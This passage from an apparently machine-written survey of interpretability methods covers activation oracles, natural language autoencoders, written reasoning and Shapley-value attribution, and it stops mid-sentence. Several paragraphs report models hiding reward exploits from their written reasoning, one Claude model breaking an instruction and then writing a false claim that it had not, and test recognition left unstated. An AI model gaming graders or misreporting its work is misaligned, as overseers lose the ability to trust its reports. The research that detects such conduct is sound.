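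A label summarises one feature across many texts, but someone investigating a single run wants to know what a particular activation contains. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to answer questions about activations. For the Dallas prompt, a researcher would save the activation v at the last token and write a second prompt containing a placeholder and a question, such as "Which state is this about?" Early in the oracle's forward pass, the software adds v to the placeholder's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

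h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The oracle then answers in words. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the hidden instructions given to a chatbot, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. The rest required the oracle to predict the words just before or after the tokens that the activations came from, and these examples could be made from any text without human labelling. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90, on newer chips, for one with 70 billion, so GPU-hours grew roughly in proportion to model size.

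They tested the oracles on 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, models had been trained on facts about fictional people, and the prompt contained only a person's name. The oracles recovered about 14% of the facts from open models and 35% from Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models correctly answered over 80% of questions about these facts when asked directly, so the oracles missed most of the facts these models could recall.

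An oracle's wrong answers look like its right ones because its training doesn't reward it for expressing doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle may also answer correctly without drawing on any information specific to the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that for some tasks, descriptions of activations added nothing to what a model could work out from the input text.

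### Translating an activation into text and back

An oracle needs a question, and the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z of a few paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Both train to reduce the average error

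L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with several sampled descriptions of each activation and a higher reward for those that lead to a smaller error.

This objective does not require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. After this step, the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and the joint training raises this to 60–80%.

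The descriptions have led to discoveries that researchers could confirm in other ways. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Russian appeared in the descriptions long before the answer began, which suggested that the model had treated the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

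The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested without saying so in writing. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated this recognition in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned it in writing. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. This supports using the rate to compare tests, but the rate isn't the probability that a model recognises a particular test.

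Individual claims in the descriptions are much less reliable. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, split descriptions from the four autoencoders Anthropic had released into separate claims. Between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Yet a judge model that saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The descriptions evidently carry a lot of information about the text, much of it through false details on the right theme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but Lek and colleagues found that it rose in the three models they trained.

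These rates compare descriptions with the text, but the activation might contain something that the text doesn't. "Texas" appears nowhere in the Dallas prompt, yet a description that mentions it could be accurate. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tests descriptions against the activation more directly, by replacing specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time, and checking whether the reconstruction gets worse. It did for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The test misses a lot, since a similar check detected a topic only 28% of the time when the topic was known to be present. However, probes also recovered specific facts from the activations far less well than the general topic, so many of the details were probably never in them.

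Training does little to correct this because it compares a description with one activation and never with a false description. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a reconstructor to choose between descriptions. It picked the right description over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it picked correctly in 60.2% of 35 cases (standard error 6.7 points), which is compatible with guessing.

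Some true information also earns no reward. If several activations fit a description, the reconstructor does best by outputting their average direction. When every activation and every output has length 1, the lowest expected error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the activations that fit. Suppose the activations point north, south, east or west equally often. The description "east or west" rules out half of them, but the average is zero and the error is 2, the same as with no description. Lek and colleagues changed the reward to account for the whole range of activations that fit. This kept much of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

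In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded the verbalizer directly for claims that a judge model could confirm. Using this reward briefly at the end of training made the claims more accurate, but using it throughout made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. Longer training on reconstruction improved the reconstruction but made the descriptions less useful for identifying the period of a book or the method behind a mathematical answer.

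Natural language autoencoders also take far more computation than oracles. The reinforcement stage for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. Describing each activation then takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts.

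These methods seldom identify causes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter a particular behaviour. Its predictions were no better with access to an oracle, a natural language autoencoder or automatically labelled sparse autoencoder features than with the conversation alone. The tools usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour. The same kinds of tools had helped with models trained to hide something, where the conversation contains less evidence.

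### The model's own written reasoning

Reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers requires no extra training or access to activations, and another model can easily do it. But the reasoning may leave out what determined the answer.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured such omissions in 2025. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, presumably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude acknowledged it 25% of the time and R1 39%. In a second experiment, models learned to exploit flaws in how their training environments awarded points. They did this in more than 99% of cases, but in five of six environments they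 mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

A model can use a hint like this without any reasoning, which may make the hint easy to omit from its written reasoning. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, later used hints that took several steps to work out, and the models nearly always wrote the steps down. Written reasoning may therefore be most informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without it.

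That protection weakens as models become able to do more in a forward pass, and the developers' reports on Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra that Lindsey cited suggest that this is happening. Audits at Anthropic had already found apparent examples. Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added a line to its program stating that it had used none. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, though the model wrote nothing of the kind. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers found similar signs of a grader while training Claude Opus 4.8, when neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. The program itself contains the false statement, but the evidence of a motive comes from the autoencoder, which often invents details.

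Developers can also train a model to explain its own behaviour better. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter their own behaviour. The models improved on new kinds of prompt and on hint experiments absent from their training. Training them to explain their behaviour in free text gave mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points on hint experiments but only 2 on a more general set of questions, so success with planted hints may not carry over to other questions.

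### Agents that run the experiments

The prompt changes in these studies came from an agent, a language model that can use tools and act over many steps. Karvonen and colleagues had a model search ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour, and an agent then ran 5 to 15 experiments on each case. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two inputs a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30, which suggests that the original names caused it. An investigation costs $1 to $2 with a leading model as the agent. Because the agent changes only prompts, the work doesn't grow with the number of neurons or features, though each response from a larger model costs more. The result shows which part of the prompt mattered but doesn't explain the model's internal computation.

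Success is easiest to measure when researchers have planted the answer. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. In 2025, Trenton Bricken and co-authors had AI agents investigate why the model behaved oddly. A single agent identified the cause in 13% of runs, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Running more agents is simple, so a larger budget can raise the success rate, but even the pooled investigations failed more than half the time.

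Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with a different agent. Agents given descriptions from a natural language autoencoder could find the cause without access to the training data, while agents given sparse autoencoders could not do so reliably. The descriptions did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. Autoencoders trained on a later layer did not reveal the cause, and someone investigating an unknown problem would not know in advance which layer to use. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which is the kind the autoencoder supplies.

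Without a planted answer, evaluators usually compare an explanation with what human researchers concluded. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines agents that study circuits by proposing a function for each part, testing it and revising the proposal. Their explanations appeared to agree with those of human experts, but closer examination showed that this agreement hid problems with the evaluation. Such explanations are open-ended, can differ from run to run and often can't be checked against an established right answer. An agent could also match a published analysis because that analysis was in its training data. Karvonen and colleagues avoid needing an established explanation to compare against by scoring predictions only against measured experimental results. They don't treat the agent's written explanations as correct, because they expect many to be partly wrong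 or to miss important causes.

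## Why an importance score is not a cause

Even an exact Shapley value can mislead someone who reads it as a cause. Suppose an applicant's savings get a high score in a loan-approval model. A reader might conclude that the model uses savings, that people with savings are more likely to repay, or that this applicant would get the loan if she saved more. Anyone who can run the model can check whether it uses savings. Whether savers repay more often is a fact about borrowers, and whether saving more would help this applicant depends on both the model and her finances. In their critique of the field, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observe that "explanation" in explainable AI generally refers to how a model works, not how the world works. Readers of importance scores often want to know about the world too.

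### Filling in a missing input

Computing a Shapley value requires the model's output when some inputs are missing. For text, a placeholder can replace a missing word. For a table of numbers, researchers usually average over values that the missing inputs might have had, and they disagree about which values to include. Let S be the set of inputs that keep their actual values x_S. Conditional Shapley values use

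v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

which averages over only the cases that share the values x_S. Interventional Shapley values use

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

which fixes x_S and draws the other inputs from all the data, whether or not they usually occur with x_S.

The choice matters even for the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. Suppose both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the actual input is (1, 1). When x₂ is 1, the average of x₁ is 0.8.

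| Inputs kept | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

A Shapley value averages what an input adds over the two possible orders. The conditional values are

x₁: [(1 − 0) + (1 − 0.8)] / 2 = 0.6

x₂: [(0.8 − 0) + (1 − 1)] / 2 = 0.4

The interventional values are 1 and 0, and both sets add up to the model's output of 1. The 0.4 reflects a real association, since someone who learns only that x₂ is 1 should raise their estimate of the output from 0 to 0.8. But changing x₂ never changes the output.

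This seems to contradict the rule that an input with no effect on the output gets a score of zero. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, explain that the rule holds for the function v, which does change when x₂ becomes known. The rule need not hold for f, the model that people want explained. They therefore argue that researchers should use interventional values.

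Their argument separates a property of a person or object from the number that somebody types into the model. Income and savings may affect each other in the applicant's life, but typing a new income into the model leaves the savings entry as it was. The typed numbers are the causes of the output, so the effect of setting some of them is simply

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

This is the interventional v. Computing it requires no knowledge of what causes what outside the computer.

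### The case for conditional values

In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee defined SHAP, the most widely used set of Shapley methods, with conditional averages. These are hard to estimate, so their software assumed independent inputs and used the interventional average as an approximation. Kjersti Aas and co-authors later developed better estimates of the conditional average. Janzing and colleagues consider this a step in the wrong direction because they think the interventional average was the right quantity all along. They note that the SHAP developers have since switched their method for decision trees to the interventional average.

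Defenders of conditional values object that the interventional average includes impossible cases. In a model of house prices, it can combine the floor area of a studio with the room count of a mansion. The model was never trained on such a house, so its output for one is close to arbitrary but still affects the scores. Dylan Slack and co-authors showed in 2020 that a dishonest developer could exploit this. Their classifier used race to make decisions about real people but switched to a harmless rule on the unrealistic inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations hid the discrimination.

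Conditional values can also be useful to an auditor. If x₂ is an applicant's ethnicity and x₁ is a postcode, a nonzero score for x₂ is a sign that the model's decisions differ between groups even though ethnicity is not an input. An auditor who misreads the score may accuse the lender of entering ethnicity into the model. In 2020, Hugh Chen and co-authors, including Lundberg and Lee, argued that the choice between conditional and interventional values should depend on the purpose. A bank that wants to know how its model treats applicants needs interventional values, while a biologist looking for genes related to a disease may prefer conditional ones.

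Janzing and colleagues also compared the two numerically, using linear models f(x) = Σ α_j x_j and taking α_j(x_j − E[X_j]) as the true contribution of input j. Interventional values had much smaller errors on both simulated data and smartphone motion data. However, for a linear model this "true contribution" is exactly the interventional Shapley value, so the experiment could only measure how well each program estimates that value, not whether it is the right definition of contribution.

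Interventional scores also depend on the data, even though they describe the model. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, each input is independently 1 or 2, and we want to explain the output for (2, 2). If x₁ is 2 in 90% of cases and x₂ in only 10%, their averages are 1.9 and 1.1, so their scores are 0.1 and 0.9, although the model treats them identically. Janzing and colleagues find the difference reasonable, because the rarer value does more to explain why the output is above average. The same applicant can therefore get different importance scores under the same model if the bank compares her with a different population.

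### Using causes in the world

In practice, changing one property of a person can change another. Heskes, Sijben and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, include such changes by using

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

where the intervention now happens to the person or object before anyone enters the numbers. This requires knowing why the inputs are correlated. In the model that ignores x₂, suppose that x₂ causes x₁. Setting x₂ to 1 in the world then raises the average of x₁ to 0.8, and the scores are 0.6 and 0.4. If x₁ causes x₂ instead, setting x₂ does nothing to x₁, and the scores are 1 and 0.

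Asymmetric Shapley values, an alternative by Christopher Frye and co-authors, consider only orders in which causes come before their effects. If x₂ causes x₁, then x₂ always comes first and gets the full 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for x₁. The table gives all the results for the same model and input.

| Method | What is true in the world | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Any cause of the correlation | 0.6 | 0.4 |
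| Interventional on the model's inputs | Any cause of the correlation | 1 | 0 |
| Causal Shapley values | x₂ causes x₁ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Causal Shapley values | x₁ causes x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | x₂ causes x₁ | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | x₁ causes x₂ | 1 | 0 |

Heskes and colleagues also divide each score into a direct part, from entering the new value, and an indirect part, from its effect on other inputs. When x₂ causes x₁, the whole 0.4 for x₂ is indirect. This division removes some of the ambiguity, because a reader can see that the model doesn't use x₂ and that x₂ still matters in the world. But data on two normally distributed inputs can't show which one causes the other, or whether a third variable causes both, so the researcher has to know or assume the causal structure.

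### A sensor that measures only noise

Choosing interventional values doesn't prevent every misreading. Suppose one sensor reads a signal plus interference, x₁ = s + d, and a second reads only the interference, x₂ = d. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) use this example in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* because the best predictor is obvious. Subtracting the second reading from the first, x₁ − x₂, recovers the signal exactly.

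If the readings are 5 and 3, the model outputs 2. With a baseline of zero, Shapley values, integrated gradients and gradient times input all give scores of +5 for the first sensor and −3 for the second. These scores describe the model correctly, since raising only the second reading to 4 would lower the output to 1. But the second sensor by itself carries no information about the signal, so a scientist who took its score as evidence of a source near that sensor would be wrong.

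Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another input. Stefan Haufe and co-authors described the danger this poses for brain imaging in 2014. Researchers often train a linear model to predict what a person sees or does from many recording channels, then take the channels with large weights as evidence of where the brain processes it. But a channel that records only noise can also get a large weight. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) uses a more general version of the example, in which the noise channel can even have the largest weight. If the second sensor picks up the interference at a tenth of the strength the first does, the model has to multiply the second reading by −10 to cancel the noise in the first.

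Haufe and co-authors proposed a correction for linear models. Instead of reading the weights, a researcher measures how strongly each input varies with the model's estimate of the signal, ŝ:

a_j = Cov(x_j, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

If s and d are independent, this gives 1 for the first sensor and 0 for the second. Conditional Shapley values come closer to this than interventional ones, but the second sensor's score still isn't zero. If s and d are also normal with mean 0 and equal variance, the conditional scores are 2.25 and −0.25. Learning the second reading alone doesn't change the expected output, but learning it after the first lowers the expected output from 2.5 to 2.

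Considering one input at a time avoids suppressors but misses interactions. Suppose two fair coins are independent, with heads coded as 1 and tails as −1, and the target is their product. The two coins together determine the target, but knowing only one of them doesn't help predict it. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, make this point with coins coded 1 and 0, but their example fails because each coin is then informative by itself. The average product is 0.5 when the first coin is 1 and 0 when it is 0.

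### Breakfast and diabetes

Martin and Haufe trace suppression to a general problem in causal inference. In their main example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose G to test for diabetes (Y = 1), but the patient has eaten breakfast with carbohydrate content C:

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. But if G is 135, their equation gives a probability of diabetes of about 66% when C is 60 and only 0.3% when C is 100, because a large breakfast explains the high reading without diabetes. A good model must therefore lower its prediction when C rises, so C gets a negative score. Somebody could conclude from this score that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

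Glucose is a collider here, meaning a variable with two causes on the path between breakfast and diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes become associated only among patients with the same glucose reading. Martin and Haufe remove this association by intervening on the other inputs, which they call the context, while only observing the input they are scoring:

I(X_j) = E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

The importance score averages a feature's contribution over contexts S with the usual Shapley weights. If someone sets the patient's glucose from outside, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing what the patient ate reveals nothing about the disease and breakfast scores zero. Glucose keeps a positive score because high observed glucose is still evidence of diabetes.

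The problem can also reverse the sign of a real risk factor's score. In a larger simulated example, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, but its ordinary Shapley values suggest that it lowers the risk. This again happens because the model also has glucose measurements, which body weight affects. Martin and Haufe's method restores the expected sign. In 3,000 random linear models, too, observing a collider usually changed another input's importance, while intervening on the collider did not. On real measurements of proteins in cells, the method's scores stayed closer than ordinary Shapley values to the results for each protein considered alone. Nobody knows the correct scores for these proteins, so the closer match is not independent evidence of accuracy.

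Other causal methods score the breakfast example differently. Martin and Haufe found that causal Shapley values still give C a negative score, because they explain the trained model, which uses C. Do-Shapley, a method from Yonghan Jung and co-authors, scores how much intervening on each input would change the disease itself. It gives both inputs zero because neither eating breakfast nor raising glucose causes diabetes in this example. Those scores are right for someone who wants to prevent the disease, but they don't help a doctor choose a diagnostic test. Martin and Haufe's scores would help the doctor, but not an engineer who needs to know whether the model responds to the breakfast entry.

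Their method also takes more computation than ordinary Shapley values. It requires fitting two models for every input and context, or up to 896 models for the seven proteins used as inputs. And it requires a correct causal graph, which they usually took as known. In the random linear models, an algorithm could recover the graph from data because the noise wasn't normally distributed, but this is rarely guaranteed in real problems.

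### Advice to a rejected applicant

Algorithmic recourse is advice on what a person could change to get a better decision. Suppose a bank grants a loan if

income + 5 × savings ≥ 225

with both amounts in thousands of dollars. An applicant has an income of 75 and savings of 25, so her total is 75 + 125 = 200. If savings stay the same, her income must rise by 25. This is the standard counterfactual explanation, which finds a small change to the inputs that would change the decision.

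But a person who earns more may also save more. If her savings rise by 0.3 for each extra unit of income, raising income by r adds r + 5 × 0.3r = 2.5r to her total. An increase of 10 is then enough, since an income of 85 and savings of 28 give 85 + 140 = 225. Amir-Hossein Karimi and co-authors used an example with these figures in 2021 to argue that recourse should recommend actions and account for their consequences.

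Both answers are correct about the model, which approves an income of 100 with savings of 25 as well as an income of 85 with savings of 28. They rest on different assumptions about the applicant's life, which no test of the model can settle. If she raises her income by 10 but saves nothing extra, her total reaches only 210 and the bank rejects her again. In 2020, Karimi and co-authors proved that without the true equations for how one change leads to another, nobody can guarantee that recourse will work. A cautious adviser can still use partial knowledge. If she knows that savings rise by between 0.1 and 0.3 per unit of income, she can tell the applicant that raising her income by 17 is enough anywhere in that range.

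The applicant could also be approved without becoming much more able to repay. If she borrowed 5 from a relative just before the bank checked her savings, her total would rise to 225, and her savings entry would cause the approval. An adviser who wants her to be able to afford the loan needs a causal claim about repayment, which the bank's formula doesn't contain.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

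The loan formula is linear, so anyone can read off what the model would do if savings rose. For more complex models, attribution scores can fail even at this purely internal question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a strong result of this kind about methods with two properties:

- completeness, which means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline
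- linearity, which here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, every input gets the score it would get from its own function alone

Interventional Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores for one case and wants to know how the output would respond if one input changed within a certain range, for example whether it would rise or fall, or whether it would change at all.

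A model with a single input is enough to see why this can fail. If the input is x = 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness requires the score to be f(1) − f(0). All three models in the table output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so the input scores 1 in each.

| Model | Just above x = 1 | Score | Gradient at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 | Rises | 1 | 1 |
| Rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls | Falls | 1 | −1 |
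| Rises to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays flat | Stays the same | 1 | 0 |

The score can also change while the behaviour near x = 1 stays the same. If the first model keeps its shape above x = 0.5 but bends upwards to reach 4 at x = 0, its score becomes 1 − 4 = −3. Completeness makes the score depend on the model's output at the baseline, which may be irrelevant to the user's question. Gradients distinguish the three models, but they describe only the effects of tiny changes.

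The general theorem needs two assumptions. Some of the baseline must lie outside the range the user is asking about, as an all-zero baseline usually does. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple bent lines outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy this, while linear models do not. Under these assumptions, for any rule that turns scores into a yes-or-no answer,

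sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct "yes" across all the models and specificity is the lowest probability of a correct "no". Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no rule can guarantee more than guessing does.

This is a worst-case result, and trained models might be better behaved, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. One of their simple families is f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For n = 2, x = 1 and a baseline with mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the score and the slope have opposite signs whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which is the case for about 30% of the models.

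They also trained networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether the scores showed how the output changed when one input moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did better on images. This is good evidence that the failure occurs in trained networks. The image result is less informative, because the test changed one pixel at a time and people seldom want to know the effect of a single pixel.

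The theorem doesn't directly cover a word that is either present or masked, because such an input has no range of nearby values. Scores for yes-or-no inputs can still mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of clinical trials that treated an eligibility criterion with a Shapley value near zero as having no effect on patients' survival. Suppose a criterion raises the measured risk by 1 when used alone and lowers it by 1 when a second criterion is also used. Its Shapley value is zero, but dropping it would change the measured risk whether or not the second criterion is used.

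*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. The paper proposes scoring groups of inputs instead of single ones, which helps when inputs matter only together. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, defining the question first and then running the model on the relevant changes. Someone who wants to know whether a watermark affects an X-ray diagnosis can vary the watermark and watch the output. This takes a few dozen runs for one input and answers the question about the model, but it doesn't produce a general ranking of all the inputs.

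### Does every explanation need a causal model?

Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, argues that explainable AI lacks agreement because researchers neglect the causal model of the system they are explaining. He groups explanations under six questions: what explains the distribution of the data, what factors generate it, how the model turns inputs into outputs, how its internal mechanisms work, why it made a particular decision, and why the decision would have been different for another input. He offers proofs that the true structural causal model is necessary and sufficient for answering all six.

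Both proofs depend heavily on Karimi's definition of a correct answer. An answer is "accurate and complete" if it matches exactly what the true causal model predicts. Someone who has the true model can therefore answer correctly by working out its predictions, which establishes sufficiency. For necessity, Karimi assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. Any model other than the true one therefore gives at least one answer that is wrong by definition. The conclusion adds almost nothing to the definition and the assumption.

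The assumption is also stronger than necessary. Let X be an input, Y an output and U random noise distributed symmetrically around zero. The models Y = X + U and Y = X − U have different equations, but they give the same answer to every question about X and Y, including what Y would have been on a particular occasion if X had been different. We can therefore answer any of those questions without knowing which equation is true. Answering a single question also usually requires much less than the whole model. For example, an adviser who knows that the loan applicant's savings rise by 0.3 per unit of income can tell her that 10 is enough, without knowing what determines her income.

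The true model isn't sufficient for an explanation in the ordinary sense either. Anyone who has a network's parameters already has an exact causal model of how it turns inputs into outputs. By Karimi's definition, those billions of numbers count as an answer to how the network works, but having them doesn't make anyone understand it. He accepts that people need simpler, higher-level causal models in terms they can follow. Most of the difficulty is in finding such a model and showing that it matches the network, and the theorems don't help with that.

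Karimi anticipates the charge of circularity by comparing the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best predictor that any data could allow, which researchers almost never have but still use as an ideal. The comparison is only partly convincing, because researchers can measure a classifier's error on new data without knowing the ideal classifier, but they can check a causal explanation in a similar way only when they can intervene. Intervening is easy with a network and often impossible with borrowers or patients. Still, the ideal is useful for classifying mistakes. For example, someone who reads the second sensor's score as a fact about the signal is mistaking a fact about the model for a fact about the world.

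### Scores as hypotheses

Karimi concedes a common objection to his position, that the required models are rarely available. Hidden common causes can cause errors when algorithms infer causal graphs from data, the data needed grows quickly with the number of variables, and several graphs often fit the data equally well. He recommends approximate models that users help refine through feedback. He also accepts that correlational scores may be enough when the aim is only to detect patterns, biases or anomalies.

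An attribution can give researchers a reason to run an experiment. If a diagnostic model gives a high score to a mark in the corner of an X-ray, a researcher can cover the mark and see whether the diagnosis changes. Researchers can catch some bad explanations this way, as well as bad models, since some attribution methods produce similar-looking maps even after the network's weights are randomised. If the diagnosis changes, the researcher has learned that the model uses the mark, but needs medical knowledge to judge whether the mark has anything to do with the disease.

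The same approach can lead to discoveries about the world. In 2024, Felix Wong and co-authors trained networks to predict which chemical compounds kill bacteria and used an explanation method to find the parts of each molecule that accounted for a high prediction. These parts suggested new classes of antibiotic. The researchers tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, and one class also reduced infections in mice. The evidence that the compounds work came from these experiments, which the explanations helped the researchers choose.

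## What interventions inside a model establish

The antibiotic researchers had to test their compounds on bacteria and mice, which vary from one to the next and can't be measured completely. In a neural network, a researcher can read every activation, set any of them to a chosen value and rerun the same prompt with nothing else changed. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe networks as closed and controlled systems, so unobserved causes, the usual obstacle in causal research, don't arise. It is still hard to turn this control into something people can understand. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that the weights and activations alone don't convey the principles behind a network's behaviour.

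### Reading a patching result

In an invented example, a researcher subtracts a model's score for a wrong answer from its score for the right one. The difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −1 on an altered prompt. When the researcher copies one activation from the clean run into the altered run, the difference rises to 3, so this patch restores (3 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 80% of the gap between the two prompts.

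The shares restored by different activations need not add up to 100%, so the 80% figure isn't this activation's portion of the total effect. The figure also depends on the measure. If the model chose only between these two answers, the three differences would correspond to probabilities of 98%, 27% and 95% for the right answer, and the same patch would restore 96% of the lost probability. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that results also vary with how the researcher alters the prompt.

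The patch shows that the clean activation is sufficient to restore most of the behaviour, given everything else in the altered run, but not that it is necessary. Suppose the right answer requires two parts, A and B, and the altered prompt changes both. Copying the clean value of A into the altered run doesn't restore the answer, because B still has the wrong value. Copying the altered value of A into the clean run destroys the answer, so A is necessary but not sufficient. If either part could produce the answer alone, A would be sufficient but not necessary.

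Joshi and colleagues argue that patching a part of a model shows only that changing that part is enough to change the output. They object to the common practice of calling such a part "the mechanism" for a behaviour, because this implies that the part is necessary and that no other part would do. They recommend patching in both directions as a practical step towards supporting the stronger claim.

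### Total, direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis, a branch of causal inference, separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Let Y(p, q) be the score difference when the model runs on prompt p but the activation under study has the value it takes on prompt q. Write c for the clean prompt and x for the altered one. Then

total effect = Y(c, c) − Y(x, x) = 4 − (−1) = 5

indirect effect = Y(x, c) − Y(x, x) = 3 − (−1) = 4

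direct effect = Y(c, x) − Y(x, x)

The indirect effect passes through the activation, and the direct effect bypasses it. The 80% above is the indirect effect divided by the total effect.

Measuring the direct effect requires another run, on the clean prompt with the altered activation. If that run gives 0, the direct effect is 1, and the direct and indirect effects add up to the total of 5. If it gives 2, the direct effect is 3, and the sum is 7 because the two routes partly duplicate each other. In the second case, putting the clean activation into the altered run restores 80% of the gap, but replacing it with the altered activation in the clean run removes only 40%.

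Jesse Vig and co-authors brought this analysis to language models in 2020, in a study of gender bias in GPT-2. They replaced an occupation such as "nurse" with "man" and measured how much of the change in the model's pronoun predictions passed through particular neurons and attention heads. A small part of the network accounted for most of the indirect effect.

The measured effect of an ablation also depends on which routes from the part to the output are left open. Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the score, and when a researcher ablates it, later heads add 1.5 more than before. The score falls by only 0.5. If the researcher also holds the later heads at their original values, the score falls by the full 2. The smaller figure measures what deleting the head would do, and the larger one measures what the head contributed to the original run. Hu and colleagues cite a study that found this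 kind of compensation in language models, in amounts that varied from one input to another.

### Testing what a part computes

If intervening on part of a model has a large effect on the output, that part matters, but Hu and colleagues warn that the same effect may fit several accounts of what the part does. To test one account, a researcher has to predict exactly how an intervention will change the output. Causal abstraction makes such tests systematic. It is the claim that a simple high-level causal model and a network respond alike to matching interventions.

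Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate interchange interventions, a form of activation patching, with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that the network first computes a + b at some location and then adds c. On (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. To test the hypothesis, the researcher runs it on (1, 2, 3) again but replaces the activations at that location with those from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the location holds a + b, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

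However, an output of 12 doesn't establish what information the location holds. The table shows what the network would output if the location held other information, both for this swap and for one that uses (4, 7, 9) instead.

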